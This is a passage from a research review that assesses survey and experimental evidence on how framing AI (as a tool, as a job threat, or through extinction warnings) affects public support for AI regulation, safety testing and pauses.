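Describing AI as a tool is meant to remove the sense of rivalry. Among the sources in this report, the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, makes the most detailed case for this approach in its guide *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute argues that people tend to see technology as opposed to humankind, which feeds fears of replacement and hides the role of the people who design and use AI. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

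In interviews and focus groups, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured by this. The institute considers that a success because it wants the public to pay attention to biased data and the harm it does to marginalised communities. The same reassurance could make it harder to campaign about loss of control.

The evidence for the definitions is modest. In a pilot survey, the FrameWorks Institute showed each of 250 people one of five definitions, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. In larger experiments, which did include a control group, two explanations of how people are involved in building and using AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, but only one of these effects was statistically significant.

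Framing AI as a tool could still help build support for rules. People who think AI develops by itself may see no point in regulating it, like the truck driver who felt he could do nothing to control it. After seeing the institute's definition, focus group participants began to talk about humans deciding how best to use AI. People who find control more believable may be more willing to demand it, even if they are less afraid.

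But the same frame can shift responsibility from companies to users. The institute found that people who regard AI as an objective tool tend to blame the user for its harms. They want to stop individual "bad actors" and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. Someone told that AI is like a power drill might support punishing criminals who misuse it but see no reason to test it before release. The institute therefore recommends explaining how developers' choices and biased data cause harm, as well as defining AI as a technology.

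Its surveys asked about audits, limits on data and a federal AI department, but the evidence it gives for its definitions concerns understanding, not support for these policies. None of the experiments above compared a message presenting AI as a rival with one presenting it as a tool and then asked about the same safety policy. The indirect evidence suggests that reassuring messages reduce support less than safety campaigners might fear. The benefits article did not detectably reduce support for regulation, and the fall in support after Brodeur and colleagues' positive text was small and uncertain. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech slightly reduced demand for political intervention.

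The definition may also be out of date. The institute ran its large survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when far fewer people had used AI that carries out tasks by itself. Someone who has watched an AI system write and run a program may not accept that it only finds patterns. Telling people that AI isn't conscious could also mislead them about alignment risk, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

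## Whether job-loss warnings create demand for AI rules

Someone who hears that AI will take millions of jobs may want the government to restrict AI, to compensate the workers who lose out, or to do nothing. Only the first response would directly help a campaign for testing rules or a pause. Messages about jobs scored highest in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, but we can't tell from a high score which of these responses the messages produce.

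Brookings, a research institution in Washington, sorts policies on AI and work more finely. "Brakes" restrict automation to buy time, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, and "buffers" strengthen the safety net. "Shifts" include changes to the length of the working week and to who shares in the wealth AI produces. Brakes come closest to what AI safety campaigners want, but they don't necessarily make AI safer. For example, a tax on firms that replace staff with software would slow the spread of AI through offices, but it wouldn't reveal whether a new model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

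### Self-interest and concern for society

People can arrive at any of the three responses by thinking about themselves or about others. The reasons in the table are inventions.

| Response | Self-interest | Concern for society |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | "Slow it down, or I'll lose my job." | "Slow it down, or half the town will be out of work." |
| Compensate workers | "If AI takes my job, I'll need benefits." | "People who lose their jobs to AI did nothing wrong, so we should help them." |
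| Do nothing | "I'm good with computers, so I'll be fine." | "New technology has always created new jobs." |

Much research on automation assumes that people act out of self-interest, so those who feel that technology puts their own jobs at risk want insurance such as unemployment benefits. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) calls this the risk-insurance framework and offers an alternative, the sociotropic model, in which people who feel safe themselves support help for others. This needn't be pure altruism, because mass unemployment also harms people who keep their jobs. The paper cites research in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution.

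The evidence suggests that job-loss warnings work more through concern for society than through self-interest. If self-interest were the main reason, warnings should mainly affect people whose own jobs are exposed to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for AI regulation did not differ by occupation, though it rose with perceived risk. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the politician's pessimistic speech about AI increased demand for intervention without making people think they were any more likely to lose their own jobs to technology.

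Americans also seem to worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people, in which 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones appeared, and 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs. Only 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year. This gap probably overstates the difference, because only the last question had a one-year limit. Parents who worry about young workers may also be thinking of their own children.

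When the question gave no cause, slightly fewer people (52%) were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so it shouldn't worry more people than job loss in general. Some respondents may have used the question about AI to express unease about the technology. If so, polls on job fears partly measure general attitudes to AI.

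### Whether a nearer date makes people want more rules

Campaigners who warn about jobs often stress how soon the losses will come. To test whether this helps, Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which put the arrival of job-threatening "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

The survey ran in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), so the nearest date was less than three years away. In each text, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as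 a universal basic income, retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Menon and Zhang compared the three warnings with each other to test whether urgency matters, and with a control group to test whether a warning matters at all. Nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three warnings made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

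When the three texts are taken separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people found a distant date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance, since even if all three texts had similar true effects, one could easily reach significance while the others fell just short.

The result is evidence against a surge in support, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects on policy views. With four groups of about 610 people each, by the formula given earlier, it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between two dates for a policy that half of people support. Comparing all three warnings combined with the control group lowers that threshold to about 6.5 points. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, an effect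 this experiment could barely have detected.

AI has improved a lot since March 2024, and public opinion has changed with it. If people ignored the 2026 date because they did not believe it, a date three years away might persuade more of them now. In another March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 67% of respondents distrusted statements by government and technology leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses. In January, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

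There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect today. Pew Research Center's surveys showed that more Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so fewer people would learn something new from a warning. Battiston and colleagues found that their pessimistic speech increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand. People who remember earlier forecasts of job losses may also discount the next one, because 2026 is nearly over and most teachers and nurses still have their jobs.

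The finding about dates is therefore the most likely to have changed. The finding that policy views did not change looks more likely to hold, because Zhang had found the same thing before generative AI was widely used. Haslberger and colleagues describe a series of studies Zhang published in 2022, in which information about automation risks, some of it about people's own jobs, changed what people believed about those risks but not which policies they supported.

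### When the warning concerns a person's own work

Other experiments have found that job-loss messages can raise support for AI regulation, at least among some people. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about how technology will affect either routine work or white-collar, cognitive work. A placebo group did not see this news. Heinrich and Witko expected both kinds of news to increase support for regulation, and to increase it more when the news was about the reader's own type of job.

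This design can help separate concern for society from self-interest. If office workers want more regulation after reading about threats to routine work, concern for society is the more likely explanation. If they respond more strongly to news about office work, self-interest probably also plays a part. On average, people responded only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

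Knowledge may help people see what the news means for them. Someone who doesn't know what a language model can do may read that AI threatens legal work and not connect it with their own job drafting contracts. However, the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge, and people who know about technology may also be more educated or follow politics more closely. The responsive audience may also be small, since only 24% of Battiston and colleagues' control group knew that language models work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or copying the human brain.

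Demonstrating the threat to jobs may raise support for AI rules more than describing it does. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment in Spain, where information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

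These results conflict with Menon and Zhang's, whose texts did not change support for policies such as limits on automation. The type of message may explain the difference. An accountant who watches software reconcile accounts has seen evidence of what it can do, while one who reads that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 has only a forecast. The forecast also covered dozens of professions, so readers could easily assume that other professions would be affected before their own.

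One possible reason people who feel replaceable would ask for limits on technology before money is that benefits replace a wage but not the work itself, which people may value for its own sake. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups similarly talked about respect as well as pay.

Job loss to machines still seems to be a weaker political theme than job loss to other people. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others (2024) in which political messages about protecting workers were less effective when they concerned automation and AI than when they concerned immigration or offshoring. This may be because immigration and offshoring involve an outgroup of foreign workers, while most voters see a computer program as just equipment. If so, framing AI as a rival could add something that job-loss warnings lack, but only if it persuades people to see machines as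 competitors the way they see other people. The difference may also arise because voters blame politicians more for trade and immigration, which governments visibly control.

### What using AI does to people's views

Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three work tasks. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

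Using ChatGPT did not make people more likely to expect to lose their jobs, either to technology or to someone more skilled with it. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both in general and for people like them, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Yet it also increased their support for government-provided training and, on weaker evidence, for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs.

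Support for helping workers therefore rose while support for restricting AI fell. Researchers who had measured only one of these outcomes might have reported that exposure to AI makes people want more government action, or less, depending on which one they measured. Campaigners can't take demand for help with jobs as a sign of support for AI rules.

Haslberger and colleagues use the sociotropic model to explain the combination. They argue that participants expected AI to benefit them but realised that it might hurt others. This is plausible, but they inferred concern for others from the pattern of answers instead of measuring it, and they had preregistered the opposite predictions about felt risk and attitudes to AI.

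The differences between men and women also fit the explanation poorly. Men accounted for the entire increase in support for training, about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, while women's views did not change. On unemployment benefits, men's support rose by about 0.3 points and women's fell by about the same amount. That drop is hard to explain if using ChatGPT simply made people think of workers who might suffer. Men were overrepresented in the sample, which helps explain why average support for benefits appeared to rise.

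The participants were also using an early chatbot on short tasks, and only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week in their own lives. People who ask for help with an email remain in charge of it, but they may feel less secure, and less willing to trust AI without limits, if they watch a current system complete a long project on its own.

### Which remedies people prefer

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports the widest test of economic remedies. CSAIP, an organisation that promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, worked with Blue Rose Research to test 79 economic proposals. These included wage insurance, "data dividends" and a national wealth fund, along with generic proposals that did not mention AI. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose whether to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

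After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents, and 48 of them led by at least 15 points. The twelve most popular led by more than 40 points, a split of at least 70% to 30% when nobody can be undecided. Labour-market and workforce policies did significantly better than taxation, income support, or ownership and governance schemes. People strongly supported retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation, and liked holding AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

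Mentioning AI did not obviously help. CSAIP found majority support for 31 of the 48 policies that directly mentioned it. Of the 31 policies that did not, 30 must also have had majority support, since any policy with more support than opposition has a majority when there is no undecided option. This large gap may not be due to mentioning AI, because the generic policies served as benchmarks and may have been more familiar ideas. To learn whether mentioning AI reduces support, researchers would have to describe the same policy to two random halves of a sample and mention AI to only one.

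The survey tested policies rather than frames, so it can't show that fear of job loss caused the support. CSAIP warns that the brief arguments give an initial idea of how policies compare and are not guidance on messages. The survey also doesn't show whether people would rather have retraining or safety testing, because it ranked economic policies only against one another.

People seem to prefer job creation to direct payments as a response to AI job losses. When Blue Rose Research asked in a March 2026 survey how government should protect Americans from these losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs and 17% chose giving people money directly. No government intervention was the choice of 15%, including 22% of Trump voters and 8% of Harris voters. Slowing AI was not an option, so respondents who wanted to prevent the job losses had to choose a remedy for them, reject intervention or say they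 were unsure.

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports a June 2026 survey in which people could select as many policies as they liked. A tax-and-dividend proposal came first with 39.9%, so payments can be popular when people don't have to choose between them and jobs. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing, but safety campaigners can't infer from that figure which kind of action people want.

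A job-loss message can succeed politically without helping the case for AI rules. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 short videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Those that combined AI with economic populism increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In one example, the speaker predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and accused opponents of working "for the bots". The speaker then promised new jobs, healthcare and secure housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The script contained no proposal to test, slow or pause AI, and the experiments measured support for a party rather than for any policy.

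### How far concern about jobs reaches

Fear of job loss should increase support most for a pause, because a pause would delay job losses as well as more dangerous systems. It is less likely to increase support for a testing law. Employers would have more reason to trust an AI system that passes every safety test, so it might replace more workers than one that fails. Public spending on safety research would protect even fewer jobs.

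People who see AI as an economic threat seem to favour policies that delay job loss. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant share of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and that people with these beliefs tended to support such policies. CBS News found a similar link between expecting fewer jobs and wanting government to restrict AI. Both findings are only correlations, and a policy that protects particular jobs is not the same as a pause on advanced AI.

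None of the job-loss experiments described here separately measured support for safety testing, a pause on advanced AI or safety spending. Some measured support for "AI regulation", but respondents who had just read about layoffs may have taken that to mean a ban on replacing staff. On present evidence, fear of job loss mostly raises support for labour policy. It sometimes also raises support for limits on automation, particularly when people see AI doing their own work, but there is no good evidence that it raises support for safety testing.

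Campaigners might be able to extend it by explaining the connection. Brodeur and colleagues' results suggested that people change their policy views more when a message describes a problem that the policy would solve. For example, a message could argue that a pause would give workers time to retrain and inspectors time to test AI systems. But someone persuaded only by the promise of retraining might stop supporting the pause once the government funded retraining courses.

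*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment scheduled for June 2026, could clarify part of this. It randomly assigns people to one of three videos and measures support for redistribution separately from support for AI-specific regulation. It also records whether participants sign up for upskilling, which would show whether they respond by trying to protect themselves, as many people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups expected to do. For safety campaigners, the most useful addition would be separate questions about limits on replacing workers and about testing AI before release.

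## Whether extinction warnings change policy support

Warnings about extinction fit AI safety policy better than warnings about jobs. Retraining and unemployment benefits wouldn't prevent extinction, so someone who accepts the warning has a reason to want testing or a pause. But people have to believe the warning first, and extinction scored lowest of the six themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. Some critics also think the warning does harm when people believe it, because it draws their attention away from what AI is already doing to them.

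### The claim that extinction talk distracts

Richards and colleagues argue that people and institutions have limited attention, so concern about a distant extinction may keep society from dealing with the damage AI does today. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder version of this argument. The group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when highly capable existing models already need urgent governance.

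*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that extinction warnings distract from current harms into two steps. The warnings must make politicians focus on future AI, and that focus must reduce their attention to current harms. The second step is most plausible where the two problems call for different work. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might help with current harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

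In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments to test whether extinction stories make ordinary people less concerned about current harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing style.

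Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they judged how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

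The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The *p*-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
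| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines modestly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the full range on the 5-point scale and about 3% on the 10-point scale. They did not make people think AI was less capable of immediate harms, and in the first study they made people think it was slightly more capable.

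The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which just missed significance after the adjustment. It might be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program can seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the same people rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, and neither change appeared in Study 3. Based on the published figures for Study 3, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 should also have been more precise, because it had more participants and each rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated only one per category.

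Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore reasonably describes what ordinary readers think right after seeing a few headlines. Their measures are less suited to testing whether people's attention is limited, because someone rating each risk separately can give every risk a high score. In the first two studies, participants also ranked outcomes, which is closer to a real trade-off, but the rankings aren't in the article's main text.

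Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but gave both about the same rating for impact if they happened. This is odd, because human extinction would seem to matter more than misinformation. Some people may have scored both near the top of the scale, and others may have found extinction too implausible to judge. In both cases, the impact question probably didn't capture what people think about extinction.

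The experiments also don't show how talk of extinction affects institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it could still influence which problems regulators work on, which research gets funded and whose expertise counts. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A government could move its inspectors from discrimination to catastrophic risk even if voters remained as worried about both as before.

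*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little support for the wider claim either. It reports that attention to immediate AI problems has not fallen, and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This counts against the idea that existential risk has displaced immediate problems, but it doesn't rule out some distraction. ChatGPT drew more attention to AI in general, and attention to current harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

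### Results on policy that the article leaves out

Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes that matter more to campaigners, including support for a petition for responsible AI development, signing a petition and, in the second study, support for AI governance and policies. The main text evaluates only the distraction hypothesis and gives no results for these outcomes. The finding that extinction headlines don't distract people therefore isn't evidence about whether the headlines increase support for rules.

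Those results would be valuable because the studies were fairly large. The first two had 3,000 people each, so if people were divided evenly, each group had about 750. By the formula given earlier, that is enough to reliably detect a change of about 7 percentage points in the share who support a policy.

Evidence that extinction warnings change people's beliefs doesn't show that they change policy support. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, a description that made AI seem more harmful had no detectable effect on support for bans. Whether a warning changes support depends heavily on people's other beliefs, such as whether they think a law could prevent the catastrophe.

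### Fear, hope and the belief that rules can work

An experiment with 1,200 Americans, run for a University of Oxford master's dissertation, did report effects on policy support. The researcher randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

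Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They also said whether they supported a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves drugs and medical devices, and a six-month pause on some AI development. The policy questions followed the wording of a 2023 poll, and the pause question summarised different opinions on the idea.

| Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|
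| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal AI agency | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, and highest after the hope article |
| Support for a six-month pause | Strongest effect from the fear article |
| Intention to read and talk about AI risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

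The fear article increased the share of people giving existential risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%. It also cut the share giving it the lowest rating to a third of the control group's level.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency, which is the most useful finding for campaigners. It shows more directly than the message test that a warning about catastrophe can raise support for a specific safety policy.

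The evidence that hope works better than fear is weaker. Average support for the agency was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the real order could easily be different. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more for a policy that half of people support.

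The researcher also measured readers' emotions and beliefs to try to explain these effects. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, so the hope article did not seem to work by reducing fear. Its advantage appeared to come at least partly from readers finding it more credible and being more likely to think that regulation would be effective. Readers found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect.

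Like the truck driver who felt he could do nothing to control AI, people who expect a rule to fail have little reason to demand it. A long-standing idea in research on health warnings is that fear changes behaviour mainly when people also believe they can do something about the danger. Otherwise, they may try to stop thinking about the danger.

This might also help explain why Republicans, as the researcher noted, perceived more risk from AI than others did but supported regulating it less. If they doubt that a federal agency would do any good, frightening them further may not increase their support. A message about how testing would work might do more, though the experiment did not test this.

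The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on the articles because the researcher assigned the articles at random, but not the belief that regulation works. People who already like regulation probably think it works better, so their support may cause some of that belief. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so the articles may have differed in ways unrelated to fear or hope. The researcher said the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

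Fearful readers supported a pause more, while hopeful readers supported it less. This may be because people see a pause as an emergency measure, which seems less urgent after good news about safety work. A campaign for an agency could therefore sound hopeful without losing support, but the same tone might hurt a campaign for a pause. Women and older people also supported a pause more.

Alarm about less extreme dangers may also make people want AI companies to wait. In the May 2024 experiment described earlier, the article on AI's risks to jobs, education and other parts of life raised agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI. The increase was 0.31 points on a 7-point scale. The article also reduced confidence that science solves more problems than it creates, which could be a problem for campaigners who want the government to fund safety research.

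Very short warnings seem to have less effect than articles. The single "Pandora's box" sentence that Bingaman and colleagues tested had no clear effect on its own. An article has room to explain how a catastrophe might happen and what could prevent it.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people, some of whom read that using AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. This information changed their beliefs substantially, by 0.43 standard deviations, and increased their support for collective restrictions, but it had virtually no effect on their own demand for the tools. Parents may not want their own child to go without AI while classmates use it, but they may welcome a rule that applies to everyone.

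People who fear for their jobs can retrain, but nobody can protect themselves alone against an AI that threatens everyone. An extinction warning could therefore be more likely to make people demand a law, provided they believe the law could work. This is a guess, because the schools experiment concerned a mild and familiar harm.

### The objections a warning meets

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed written explanations from a new sample of 1,101 Americans, 342 of whom disagreed. The table shows how often those who disagreed gave each reason,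 and one answer could contain several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

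Many of those who put other problems first objected to the statement's comparison of AI with other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others named climate change, which the statement did not mention. The younger half of the sample put other problems first more often than the older half (43.3% against 27.8%). A campaigner speaking to students might therefore do better to leave out the comparison, although Rethink Priorities did not test this.

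People can disagree with the statement and still support safety policy. Some thought AI should be "carefully used and monitored" but did not believe it could cause extinction. One respondent was more worried about governments using AI against their own citizens. Another disagreed because they expected regulation to prevent extinction, which is close to an argument for regulation. An extinction warning can fail to persuade all these people, even though a message about testing or surveillance might persuade them.

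The objection that AI is not a threat yet has probably weakened since 2023. One respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. After three years of rapid progress, fewer people are likely to judge AI by Siri. But many respondents also seemed to assume that a danger can be dealt with once it arrives. Advocates could address this in their warnings by explaining why rules and tests take years to develop, without having to claim that disaster is near.

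Respondents who expected people to stay in control often said that AI only does what humans program it to do, or that someone could switch it off. A frightening message that doesn't address these beliefs gives them no reason to change their minds. Rethink Priorities suggests testing whether correcting such beliefs increases support. Very few respondents mentioned science fiction, so campaigners may not need to worry much about reminding people of *Terminator*, though people don't always write down every reason they doubt a claim.

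These reasons come from an unweighted online sample, and people can be wrong about why they hold an opinion. Someone who dislikes the statement may write down the first objection that comes to mind, then think of another if a campaigner answers it.

### When people report their own change of mind

When Noah Wilson, an advocate who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, talked with friends and family, they often objected that people had always feared new technology and the disasters never came, or that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn against anyone. He then ran a pilot study to test whether short texts could persuade people. After spending an average of three minutes with the material, about 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation, including 32% who said "much more supportive", and 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic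 risks.

These figures are much more impressive than anything from the controlled experiments, but they don't measure the same thing. Wilson recruited 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, and gave each one of four texts: a description of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. Participants then said how the reading had affected their concern and their support for regulation. Wilson had no control group and didn't measure support beforehand.

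People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their views. Someone who would rate her support for regulation at 6 out of 7 both before and after reading an article may well say it made her more supportive, because she agreed with it. She may also say so because she guesses that the researcher hopes to hear it, particularly if he is a friend.

By contrast, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared people's answers before and after reading, and only 20% raised their estimate of the risk. The questions and texts differed from Wilson's, so this comparison can't show exactly how much his method inflated the numbers. But the gap between 20% and 79% is hard to explain by better writing alone.

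In the May 2024 experiment, the perceived importance of federal regulation rose by 0.21 points, which gives a sense of how large a real change in policy support might be. The average would rise by that much if about one person in five moved up one point and everyone else gave the same answer as before. Wilson's figure would suggest that four in five had moved up one point.

Wilson concludes that the study confirms public opinion is easy to influence, and cites a "medium" effect on concern. That figure measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people. The story about gradually losing control did best and the text about literal goals did worst, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and with about 25 readers per text they could easily be chance.

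Surveying people before and after an event avoids asking them to judge their own change, but it still lacks a comparison group. The size of the change can also be misleading. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of existential risk at the Harvard talk rose by 20 points, but the average rose by only about 6, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump to the next range if fairly few people changed their answers. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times.

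In the same survey, agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Audience members had just listened to Nate Soares, who argues that AI poses an extinction threat and is one of the survey report's two authors, so some may have felt pressure to agree more strongly. The moderator had put counterarguments to him, which makes the event more realistic than a one-sided article. But the audience's agreement was unusually high from the start. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

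The survey did not ask about any particular law. Strong agreement that AI risk should be a global priority may not lead people to support a pause or, as The Argument's poll suggested, to vote on the issue.

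## Whether the findings hold across countries and in the Global South

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in the United States or western Europe, and the one that told people machines outperform them included only Americans. To use the results, a campaigner in Brazil, Kenya or India needs to know what people there already think about AI and how much a message would change their minds.

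A country's initial support for AI safety policy and the effect of a warning on that support can vary independently. Half of people in one country and 80% in another might want AI tested before release, yet the same warning might raise support by 5 percentage points in both. Or support might start at 60% in two countries, and the warning might raise it by 10 points in one and not at all in the other. Polls measure only initial support. To compare effects, researchers have to randomly assign the same message in each country, and very few have done so outside the West. The evidence is thinnest for the Global South, a loose name for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

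### A test in four Latin American countries

The most relevant experiment comes from the Inter-American Development Bank. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement*, Scartascini (2025) registered a test of job-loss headlines on 4,147 people, split roughly evenly among Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. The registry lists no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere, so only the design can be assessed.

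All participants first read that AI can learn and make decisions independently. They next said whether AI might replace their own job and which social group would suffer most from unemployment caused by AI. A computer then assigned them to four equal groups.

| Group | Headline |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Mass job loss | AI could eliminate up to 60% of current jobs, according to PwC, McKinsey and the World Economic Forum |
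| Slow change | AI can automate only 5% of tasks, with no effects for at least a decade, according to Goldman Sachs |
| "Pointless" jobs | AI will eliminate meaningless jobs, which could free people for more meaningful work |

Finally, they all answered the same question about what the government should do if AI reduces the need for human labour. The options were to make firms keep their workers, to tax people who still have jobs and subsidise those who don't, not to intervene, or to give no opinion.

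Because people have to choose, the question can show whether a warning makes them want to restrict employers or compensate workers. American experiments on job loss mostly let people support both. But none of the options is a safety policy. The subsidy is also explicitly tied to higher taxes on people with jobs, while the rule for firms seems free, so the rule may well prove popular whatever people read.

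The control group had also just read that AI makes its own decisions and considered whether it would take their jobs. The experiment therefore measures what a headline adds for people who are already thinking about AI and unemployment. If the headline about mass job loss shows no effect, the reason may be that the earlier questions had already affected everyone in the same way the headline would have.

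By the formula given earlier, the experiment can reliably detect a shift in support of about 6 points across the four countries combined, if half of people support the policy. Within one country, each group has only about 260 people, so the smallest shift it can reliably detect rises to about 12 points. Reliably detecting that a headline works better in Brazil than in Mexico would require the two effects to differ by about 17 points. The results could show whether job-loss headlines work in these countries taken together, but they will probably reveal little about differences between them.

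The timing of the registration is another reason for caution. Scartascini registered the experiment on August 21, 2025, a day after it began and five weeks before its planned end, yet the entry already gives the exact final sample size. If he wrote the entry after seeing data, it protects less against choosing an analysis to fit the results.

### Job-loss forecasts in China

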